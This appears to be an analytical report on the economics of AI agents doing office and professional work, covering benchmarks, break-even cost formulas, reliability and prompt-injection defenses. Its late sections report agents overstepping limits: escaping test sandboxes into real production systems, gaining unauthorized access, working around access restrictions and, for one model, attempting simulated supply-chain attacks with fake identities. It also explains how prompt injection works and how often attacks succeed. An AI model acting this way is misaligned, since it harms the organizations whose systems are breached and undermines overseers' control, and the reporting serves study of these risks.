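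| | GDPval, GPT-5.5 | Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all the work | $79,000 | $144,000 |
| Value of the successful work, at average prices | $67,000 | $23,000 |
| Cost of an average job done by a person | $361 | $600 |
| Average cost if the agent tries first and a person redoes the failures | $148 | Up to $798 |

The successful work could be worth less than the table shows. Longer GDPval tasks are worth more, and models win fewer of them. If Fable 5 succeeded mostly on freelance projects near the median price, its 38 successes would be worth only about $7,600.

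Fable 5 can cost up to $150 per project. Even if it were free, trying it before hiring a freelancer would cost $648 on average, more than the freelancer's $600, because the customer pays for checking every time and for redoing the work 84% of the time. At $150, the agent would have to succeed on about 49% of projects for the customer to break even. The customer could do better by giving it only the kinds of projects it does well, or by rejecting obviously bad work at a glance.

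Freelancer.com listings for jobs correcting AI-generated work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Graphic design was the most common category, which fits the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Freelancers complained that clients expect quick, cheap repairs, though the work can take as long as starting over. One illustrator turned down $500 to fix 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book because the client expected each to take about 15 minutes.

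On GDPval, checking now costs more than redoing the failures ($86 against $55), so customers would gain more from cheaper checking than from a few more points of success. But skipping the check is risky. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing products were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, or nearly 2% of all tasks. At that rate, a customer who saved $86 per task by not checking would lose money if the average catastrophic mistake cost more than about $4,700. OpenAI's savings estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes. GPT-5.5 presumably makes fewer of them.

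By this calculation, a customer using GPT-5.5 saves about $220 per task after paying for checking and redoing but before paying the lab, so that is the most a lab could charge. At that price, a lab would need to sell about 900 million tasks a year to take in $200 billion, roughly Anthropic's target for 2028. That is the full-time work of three million people. At $7 a task, it would need to sell about 29 billion tasks, the full-time work of more than 90 million people. Competition between labs will probably keep the price much closer to $7 than to $220.

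### Newer tests of professional work

Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 test by academics from more than 40 institutions, covers a wider range of professional work. Its public part has 122 tasks from 55 specialized industries. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists both a pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, and a score that appears to give partial credit.

| Model | Pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
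| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Scores on Agents' Last Exam have also risen quickly. In June 2026 the best agent, running GPT-5.5, passed 24% of the tasks, and most agents passed none of the hardest ones, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The tasks may have changed since then, so later scores aren't strictly comparable.

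The best agent earned 77% of the credit on average but failed more than half of the tasks. For a customer who pays only for finished work, a person would still have to find and finish the missing parts.

The models in the table score within four tasks of each other, but GPT-6 Astra produced 5.1 million tokens on the whole test and Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million. As in coding, customers can get nearly the same results with far fewer tokens.

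APEX-Agents is closer to the professions that the labs most want to sell to. The data company Mercor built it around long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In July 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 40.0% on a Mercor APEX test, without specifying which one. The result counts only one attempt per task. That score is similar to those on Agents' Last Exam and far below those on GDPval.

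### How far to trust the scores

All of these tests are small. OpenAI's published GDPval set has five tasks per occupation, too few to show whether models are better at law than at accounting. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. Either the difference is noise or the test has become too easy to show the benefit of the more expensive model.

The Remote Labor Index does not publish a margin of error, but 38 successes in 240 projects would imply a range of roughly 11% to 21%. Even with that uncertainty, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

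Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers would like to use AI models instead. Artificial Analysis already does this with OpenAI's 220 published tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. However, the grader runs on GPT-5 and was less reliable on OpenAI's stronger models, and models often rate their own writing higher than other writing.

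The Center for AI Safety had less success with its AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's average score for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in almost the same order as the human evaluators, so an automated grader can still show which model is better. But a customer who relied on it to accept work would pay for a lot of bad projects.

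OpenAI also has an obvious interest in GDPval, but it published the 220 tasks, and its launch paper ranked Anthropic's model above OpenAI's. The newer scores come from a product announcement, however, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that OpenAI left rivals out of several other comparisons in that announcement. Because the tasks are public, future models may also be trained on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The Remote Labor Index avoids most of this risk by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private.

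Scale AI, Mercor and Snorkel AI have the opposite interest because, like Surge AI, they sell training data. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* combines eight tests into a Digital Work Index, on which the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 23.62. As the title suggests, Snorkel chose tests that models still do poorly on, so the low score partly reflects that choice.

GDPval gives a model one attempt at each task, whereas in practice a user would send a bad draft back with comments. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings formula is too harsh because it ignores this. But a user who has to write a complete brief and then correct several drafts is doing part of the job. GDPval therefore probably understates a model's value as an assistant and overstates how close the model is to replacing the person who does the work.

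## Can agents do general office work on a computer?

Agents can do most short office chores on a computer, but they still fail at most jobs that would take a person an hour or two. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of these longer jobs, the best agents finished roughly 30% to 45% in the second half of 2026, up from about 20% in June. Paying a clerk to do a two-minute chore still costs less than using a leading model. On longer jobs, the savings from using an agent depend on whether anyone can use its half-finished work.

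Coding alone probably won't get the labs to their revenue targets, so they need agents that can do general office work. GDPval gives the model every file it needs, but an office worker has to find the files first, in email, shared folders, a browser and company systems for purchasing or customer records. Many of those systems were built for a person with a screen and a mouse and have no clean way for other programs to use them directly. If an agent can use them as a person does, a lab can sell it to almost any office without waiting for someone to rewrite the software.

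### How an agent uses a screen

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as typing text or clicking a point on the screen. The software carries out the action, waits a moment and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the action worked and decide what to do next.

Anthropic released an early version of Claude's computer control in October 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) reported that Claude had trouble with scrolling and dragging, and that during one coding demonstration it stopped working to look at photos of Yellowstone. Claude could also miss anything that appeared only briefly, because it saw separate screenshots instead of continuous video.

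Newer agents still have this last weakness. In one hotel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement that a person could easily close kept moving, and its close button was somewhere else by the time the agent clicked.

An agent with a direct connection sends the booking system a command without using the window, and gets back a reply in a fixed format, including an error message if the command failed. This is faster and more exact, but it works only where someone has built the connection and given the agent access.

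### The first OSWorld test

The usual test of computer use has been *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems. After each attempt, a script checks the state of the computer to determine whether the agent completed the task. The best models completed about 12% of the tasks in 2024, while people averaged 72.36%. By the end of 2025 the best agent had just passed the human average, and in July 2026 an agent from the Chinese automation company Intelligence Indeed (2026) reached 90.2%, according to its press release.

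A top score is weak evidence that an agent can do a clerk's job, because the tasks are small. Epoch AI describes such a score as evidence that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Many of the tasks take fewer than ten steps, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, which summarizes Epoch AI's criticisms. About 15% need only typed commands and no use of the screen, and another 30% allow the agent to take shortcuts with a short program.

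XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) revised OSWorld in July 2025, so the early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. Checking only the end of a task can also hide mistakes. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and used AI judges to grade each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

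*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) replaced the chores with 108 jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the chores did. In one job, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in email, match them to bank charges, copy employee details from an old report and enter everything in an outdated web portal. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is contradictory, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another AI model that knows only certain facts.

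Each job has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent fully completes a job if it passes all of them, and the partial score gives credit for each one it passes. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs and had a partial score of 54.8%. Yuan and colleagues also compared some models by job length, and none of those models finished any job that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

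In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the new model. This is a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% does not show that agents improved more than threefold in one summer. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every job would score 74% without finishing a single job. OpenAI also used only the jobs that work without internet access, in an August version with changed tasks and grading. The most comparable earlier figure is therefore 54.8%, though it comes from a different set of jobs.

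Partial scores are often mistaken for the share of tasks completed. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, fully completed 28.25% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and had a partial score of 73%, according to the leaderboard at Steel.dev. But *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

That leaderboard and Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* provide newer results with full scoring:

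| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original version, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel's run |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer's own run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Developer's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Separate entry on Snorkel's list |
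| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 72.6% | Developer's own run, offline jobs only |

Opus 5 appears twice at the same effort setting, with very different results. The higher figure, 44.33%, doesn't match any whole number of jobs out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, so that run may have left some jobs out. Agents with partial scores near Astra's fully complete about 28% to 39% of jobs, and Astra is probably in that range.

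Scores on the original OSWorld took 17 months to rise from 14.9%, for Anthropic's first version, to the 75% that GPT-5.4 reached in March 2026. If scores on OSWorld 2.0 follow the same path from June 2026, agents will finish three-quarters of its tasks around the end of 2027. That would leave little time before Anthropic's 2028 target, though progress so far has been faster than this path.

### What the labs sell to offices

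Both labs now sell agents for office work. Anthropic has Claude Cowork, and OpenAI has ChatGPT Work and Codex, which began as a programming tool. OpenAI says that Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar.

Customers mostly get these agents as part of a subscription. OpenAI includes Astra in its plans up to a usage limit and sells credits for further use. In large companies, an administrator has to switch Astra on. Anthropic included Opus 5 in its Pro plan but moved its more expensive Fable 5 to pay-as-you-go credits in July, according to Digital Trends' *Claude Opus 5 is here*.

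An OSWorld 2.0 job cost about $25 on average with GPT-5.5, more than a month of the $20 ChatGPT plan. A lab's own costs are below its list prices, but it still can't include many of these hour-long jobs in a cheap subscription. Office work will therefore bring in large sums only if customers pay for it by use, as programmers already do.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much revenue agents now bring in from general office work. Finance, sales and similar departments account for 40% of Codex use, but those users may pay much less than programmers. Claude Code makes up 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, but coding's total share is higher, so that figure doesn't show how much comes from office work either.

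### When is the agent cheaper than a clerk?

Dividing the cost per job that Yuan and colleagues report by the number of steps gives about 11 cents a step for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40 cents for Claude Opus 4.8. At those rates, a job of 30 steps, the average on the original OSWorld, would cost $3.40 with Opus 4.7 and $12 with Opus 4.8. A person needs about two minutes for a typical OSWorld task, which would cost $1 if a clerk costs an employer $30 an hour.

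As in the GDPval calculation, the employer also has to pay someone to check the agent's work and redo the failures. Fable 5 completed 86% of the original OSWorld's tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the job, roughly the share on GDPval, the employer saves money only if the 30 steps cost less than 61% of what the clerk costs (86% minus 25%).

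| Time the clerk needs | Clerk's cost | Highest cost per step at which the agent is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $1.00 | 2 cents |
| 5 minutes | $2.50 | 5 cents |
| 10 minutes | $5.00 | 10 cents |
| 20 minutes | $10.00 | 20 cents |

At 11 cents a step, the agent costs less than a clerk on jobs that take the clerk more than 11 minutes. At 40 cents a step, the job has to take the clerk more than 39 minutes. The agent is therefore more likely to save money on jobs with a lot of reading and few clicks, such as comparing two contracts and recording the differences, than on typing addresses into a form.

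The costs per step come from long jobs, and steps in a short job are probably cheaper because the model has less history to reread each time. But a separate test of web tasks had a similar result. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that 100 tasks cost $580.87 with Fable 5, which succeeded on 80% of them. At $5.81 per task, with the same allowance for checking, the agent is cheaper only if the clerk would need at least 21 minutes.

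Costs are falling, though. Digital Trends reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0 at a little over a third of the cost. If Opus 4.7's cost per step fell by the same proportion, the break-even job length would drop from 11 minutes to about four.

On the longer jobs, a clerk at $30 an hour costs $48 for 1.6 hours of work. Sai costs $15.70 per job, and checking adds $12. If a person had to start over on the 72% of jobs that Sai doesn't finish, the average cost would be $62 per job, and Sai would have to finish 58% of jobs to break even. If a person could instead repair each failed job in half the time, the average would be about $45, slightly less than the clerk. A high partial score is therefore worth something to a customer if the person checking can quickly see which parts are wrong.

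### What an office worker knows that an agent doesn't

Agents on OSWorld 2.0 scored worst when a job depended on information that the instructions left out, such as the employee details in the old expense report. They seldom failed because they couldn't click the right button. A real company has far more such information than a test can include. An experienced employee knows which supplier sends invoices late, which of four spreadsheets is current and whose approval really matters, and may never have written any of it down.

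Giving an agent more steps doesn't make up for missing context. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the jobs whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps.

Agents also lose details during long jobs, because they mostly keep track of the work through compressed notes on their own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence for the expense claim but had the daily allowances and attachments wrong by the end. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during long sessions in Codex and search earlier parts of the work, which may help with jobs of a few hours. An office worker also has to remember what a client agreed to last month and notice when that agreement no longer applies. OSWorld 2.0 can't measure this, because its jobs take hours rather than weeks.

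Agents are also poor at knowing when to ask for help. Some submitted a visa application with missing financial documents instead of asking the user for them. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps, asks when the answer could change the outcome and waits before consequential decisions. Even if it does, an agent in an office would also have to choose whether to ask the manager, the accountant or the client, and know which of them shouldn't see the question. The test doesn't measure this because it has only one person to ask.

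An agent may finish a job and get it wrong without anyone noticing. Composio's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* tested whether two models could find the customer support tickets that had missed their deadlines. GLM-5.2, a cheaper Chinese model, returned a neat list of the wrong tickets. Composio thought a person skimming the list would almost certainly have approved it. A programming agent would have had a test to check its work against. On OSWorld 2.0, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

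### Will direct connections make the screen unnecessary?

Some people expect agents to click through menus only temporarily, because software companies can connect their programs to agents directly, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. This can save many steps. In another of Composio's tasks, Fable 5 changed a setting in a business program in 45 seconds with three commands. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per job on OSWorld 2.0, though the jobs differ too much for a fair comparison. A customer who could choose would still rarely pay for hundreds of screenshots. Composio sells direct connections, so it has an interest in showing that they work better.

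Office staff also use websites their company doesn't control, such as suppliers' portals, insurers' claim forms and government sites. The owners of these sites have little reason to build a connection for another company's agent. An agent that can use a screen needs only an ordinary login, although some sites block automated visitors.

Agents can also damage the work when they bypass the screen. In a purchasing job, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, though it missed an approval that had arrived by message. Companies often put warnings and approval steps on the screen, so an agent that bypasses it may miss them.

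Giving agents direct access to files and commands doesn't fix what they are worst at. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct commands, while Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen. When both models could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the jobs and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%.

Results are similar on AutomationBench, a benchmark from Zapier, a company that connects business programs to each other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as testing whether models can complete business tasks from start to finish. The tasks presumably use such connections, yet the highest score in OpenAI's comparison was Astra's 41.4%. That was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, so agents are improving quickly here as well.

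Agents will probably use both methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) already combines them, with one part of the system clicking through programs and another running commands on the same computer. Direct connections would reduce the tokens labs can charge for on each job but make the agent cheaper than the clerk on many more jobs. As with falling token prices, revenue would grow only if the number of jobs rose faster than the tokens per job fell.

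## How reliable and secure must an agent be before companies let it act alone?

Companies can already make money from agents that fail often, as long as someone catches the failures. At the fourth milestone, agents act without supervision, so nobody is there to catch them. If nobody checks a day-long job and the average failure costs $100,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The best agents finish fewer than half of the jobs on OSWorld 2.0, which take a person about an hour and a half each.

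Attackers make it even harder to let an agent act alone. An agent that reads email and webpages will sometimes read text written to mislead it. In most of the labs' own tests, between 0.2% and 4% of these attempts succeed against the latest models, but persistent attackers succeed much more often.

### When does handing over a job pay?

The savings formula for GDPval assumed that the person checking the work catches every bad result. In practice some get through. Allowing for those, handing a job to an agent pays if

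c + r·w + (1 − p) × [(1 − q)·H·w + q·D] < H·w

Here H is the number of hours a person would need, w is that person's cost per hour, c is the agent's cost and r is the time spent checking. The agent succeeds with probability p. The checker misses a share q of the agent's failures, and each missed failure does damage D. The right side is the cost of having a person do the job. On the left, the customer always pays for the agent and the check, and also pays for a person to redo the job if the checker catches a failure, or for the damage if the checker misses it.

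Suppose a job takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, or $800 in total. If an agent does it for $50 and the person spends an hour checking the work, the customer has $650 left to cover failures.

| Checking | Share of failures missed | Damage per missed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | None | None | 19% |
| One hour | 1 in 10 | $10,000 | 62% |
| One hour | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 64% |
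| One hour | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 94% |
| None | All | $10,000 | 92.5% |
| None | All | $100,000 | 99.25% |

The first row roughly describes a programmer with good tests, which helps explain why coding agents sold well despite failing often. An agent that succeeds one time in five is worth trying if every failure shows up. When failures can go unnoticed, better checking can matter as much as a better agent. With $100,000 at stake, reducing the share of failures the checker misses from one in ten to one in 100 lowers the success rate needed from 94% to 64%.

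Without any check, the rule becomes a limit on the failure rate:

1 − p < (H·w − c) ÷ D

At 80% success, the level used for METR's 80% task horizon, leaving the day-long job unchecked saves money only if the average failure costs less than $3,750. Short jobs leave less room for error because each one saves so little. A clerk paid $30 an hour who spends six minutes on an invoice costs $3 per invoice. An agent that charges 50 cents saves $2.50, so if a wrong payment costs $500 to fix, the agent breaks even at one wrong payment in 200 invoices.

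The damage from a failure is the hardest number to estimate. Most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the research. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million, so that the average is about $10,100. A company that saw 50 failures in a trial would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive kind, in which case it would estimate the average at $100.

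### How errors add up

An agent with a small chance of error at each step has a large chance of error over a long job. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, the agent completes 36% of its jobs correctly (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it completes about 82% correctly. To reach 95%, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% at each step.

Real jobs can have many more steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per job on OSWorld 2.0. If each action had a 99% chance of success, it would have finished 4% of the jobs. In one setup it finished 18%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99.5% per action.

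This arithmetic is too pessimistic about agents that notice and fix their mistakes, as coding agents do when they rerun tests. It also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but failures can cluster on certain tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests. A company that identifies such tasks in a trial can avoid assigning them to the agent.

### Do agents succeed consistently?

Two agents with the same 80% average success rate can differ greatly in value. If an agent always succeeds at the same 80% of jobs and always fails at the rest, a company could let it do the jobs it succeeds at without supervision. If it has an 80% chance of success on every job, the company would have to check all of its work.

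*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference. The Princeton researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customers asking for refunds and booking changes. The researchers scored each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the agent's success rate over the five runs. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. The first agent above would average 1 over all tasks, and the second would average 0.36.

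Their overall reliability index combines consistency, how well the agent copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, and how well its stated confidence predicts its results. Over two years of releases, the index rose only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

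Agents did get better at estimating their chances of success. When recent models report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence after every job, and is right on 80% of them, doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Telling good results from bad ones is a separate skill, which improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. This second skill is the valuable one for a company. If an agent is right 90% of the time and is always least confident about the jobs it got wrong, a person can catch every failure by checking the fifth of jobs with the lowest confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, checking a random fifth leaves failures in 8% of all jobs.

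New agents can still fail less often than old ones with the same reliability score, because the index deliberately leaves out accuracy. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes even if its reliability score doesn't change. The study is also small, with 26 τ-bench tasks left after the researchers removed those with known errors, and it includes no model newer than mid-2026.

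Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models break τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, but when they do, the most common violation is charging or refunding the wrong amount, the kind of failure that would worry a company most. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

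### What is prompt injection?

An agent can also fail because someone attacks it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a shared document or a webpage, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

Labs have trouble preventing this because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the body of a supplier's email as one stream of text, and has to infer from context which parts to obey. Ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels. Labs train their models to give the user priority and to distrust instructions found elsewhere, which makes the mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

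An agent also can't ignore every instruction in outside material, because office documents are full of legitimate ones, such as the payment instructions on an invoice. In December 2025 OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

An agent that can recognize an attack may still fail to resist it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models first as detectors and then as agents. Some spotted a prompt injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

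### How often do attacks succeed?

Labs publish attack rates in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
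|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |

Progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would almost always succeed, so some targets must hold up against repeated attempts.

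Anthropic chose which results to publish, and other tests rank the models differently. In OpenAI's tests, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against the cheaper Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In Anthropic's comparison, the cheaper versions did worse than Sol. Results also vary by setting. In coding, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, and Anthropic's extra safeguards cut that to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the true rate could still be about 2%.

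Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, its newest Opus model, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, presumably in circumstances those tests don't cover.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times for prize money. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly better at resisting. The organizers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government AI institutes, so no single lab controlled the results.

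In this competition, an attack usually counted as successful only if the agent also didn't mention it in its final answer to the user. A checker who reads only that answer will miss nearly all failures of this kind, so q in the break-even rule is close to 1 for them, even if the checker catches most ordinary mistakes. But the attackers could see the agent's conversation with its user, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to one-step attacks.

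Chen and colleagues tested a program that ran an injection against an agent, analyzed why it had failed, revised it and tried again. Injections that succeeded on a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached 78.79% on average after revision, and up to 95.41% against some agents. The program had more help than most real attackers would get, including a report on which parts of the goal each attempt had missed. Some of its goals may also have been mild, since just changing the agent's answer could count as success. Even so, a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who keeps revising them.

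Even if only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, office agents could suffer thousands of successful attacks a year. At $7 a task, $200 billion of revenue means about 29 billion tasks a year. If one task in 10,000 involved a hostile document, agents would be exposed about 2.9 million times a year, and about 2,900 attacks would succeed. Nobody knows the real share, but hostile pages are common enough to collect. Most of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues consists of 32,187 injections from live webpages that a commercial browser agent read over about a year.

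### What do the defenses cost?

A filter can stop the agent when a page looks suspicious, but false alarms bring a person back into the work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages in ordinary web code, while Opus 5.5 flagged about 4%. Judging by the models' accuracy scores, Astra also caught more of the attacks, about 97% compared with about 80% for Opus 5.5.

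False alarms add up just as errors do. An agent that reads 20 harmless pages for a job, with a 4% chance of a false alarm on each, would stop at least once on 56% of its jobs. Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector of their own, which flagged only 1.35% of harmless pages in web code. It would interrupt 24% of such jobs. (Several of them work at Perplexity, the AI search company, which has an obvious interest in making browser agents look defensible.)

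Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do. Suppose a support request costs $5 to handle by hand and $1 with an agent, and the agent can refund at most $50. If a mistaken $50 refund is the worst it can do, the agent saves money as long as it errs on fewer than 8% of requests. Companies can therefore let agents act alone on small refunds long before they trust them with supplier payments. But the limit also keeps agents away from the expensive work, where the labs would hope to charge more.

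Approval steps, like the payment confirmations in OpenAI's dots, let agents do the expensive work but require a person to approve the consequential action. A person who needs a minute per approval can handle about 480 a day, which is enough for a small firm. A large firm would have to hire approvers as its agents took on more work. Someone who has approved 400 correct payments is also unlikely to check the next one carefully, so q probably rises with volume.

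The strictest defense is to keep untrusted material from controlling what the agent does. Microsoft marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart, a technique it calls spotlighting. It has also developed a system called FIDES that tracks where information came from, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. With this tracking, ordinary software can block an action because outside content influenced it, whatever the model outputs. Of these defenses, only this one can offer a guarantee rather than a lower rate of successful attacks. It is also the most restrictive, because some jobs, such as processing invoices, require the agent to act on outside documents. A company can loosen the rules for known suppliers, but it has to write those rules itself and keep them up to date.

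### When agents exceeded their authority

In 2026, several agents did things no one had authorized, even though no attacker had misled them. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

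The milder cases are more relevant to a customer's everyday risk. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and reported minimal real-world impact. But a company that gives an agent a task and a login could see the same behavior, because Claude ignored these limits while trying to finish its task.

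Newer Claude models break out of their environment less often, at least in tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior elsewhere harder to predict.

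OpenAI reported a similar improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in one of the company's tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But outside evaluators found that Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI included those findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but not in its launch announcement. The card's change log now adds that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A customer deciding whether to drop an approval step has little evidence beyond such tests.

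### What customers and insurers did next

Customers don't seem to have left over the incidents. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter that began just before the July disclosures. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, after its own incidents, but the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a disappointing model. The worst cases happened in the labs' own tests, and most paying customers still supervise their agents, so the incidents gave them little reason to cancel. Any effect on customers who were about to remove supervision would be much harder to see in the revenue figures.

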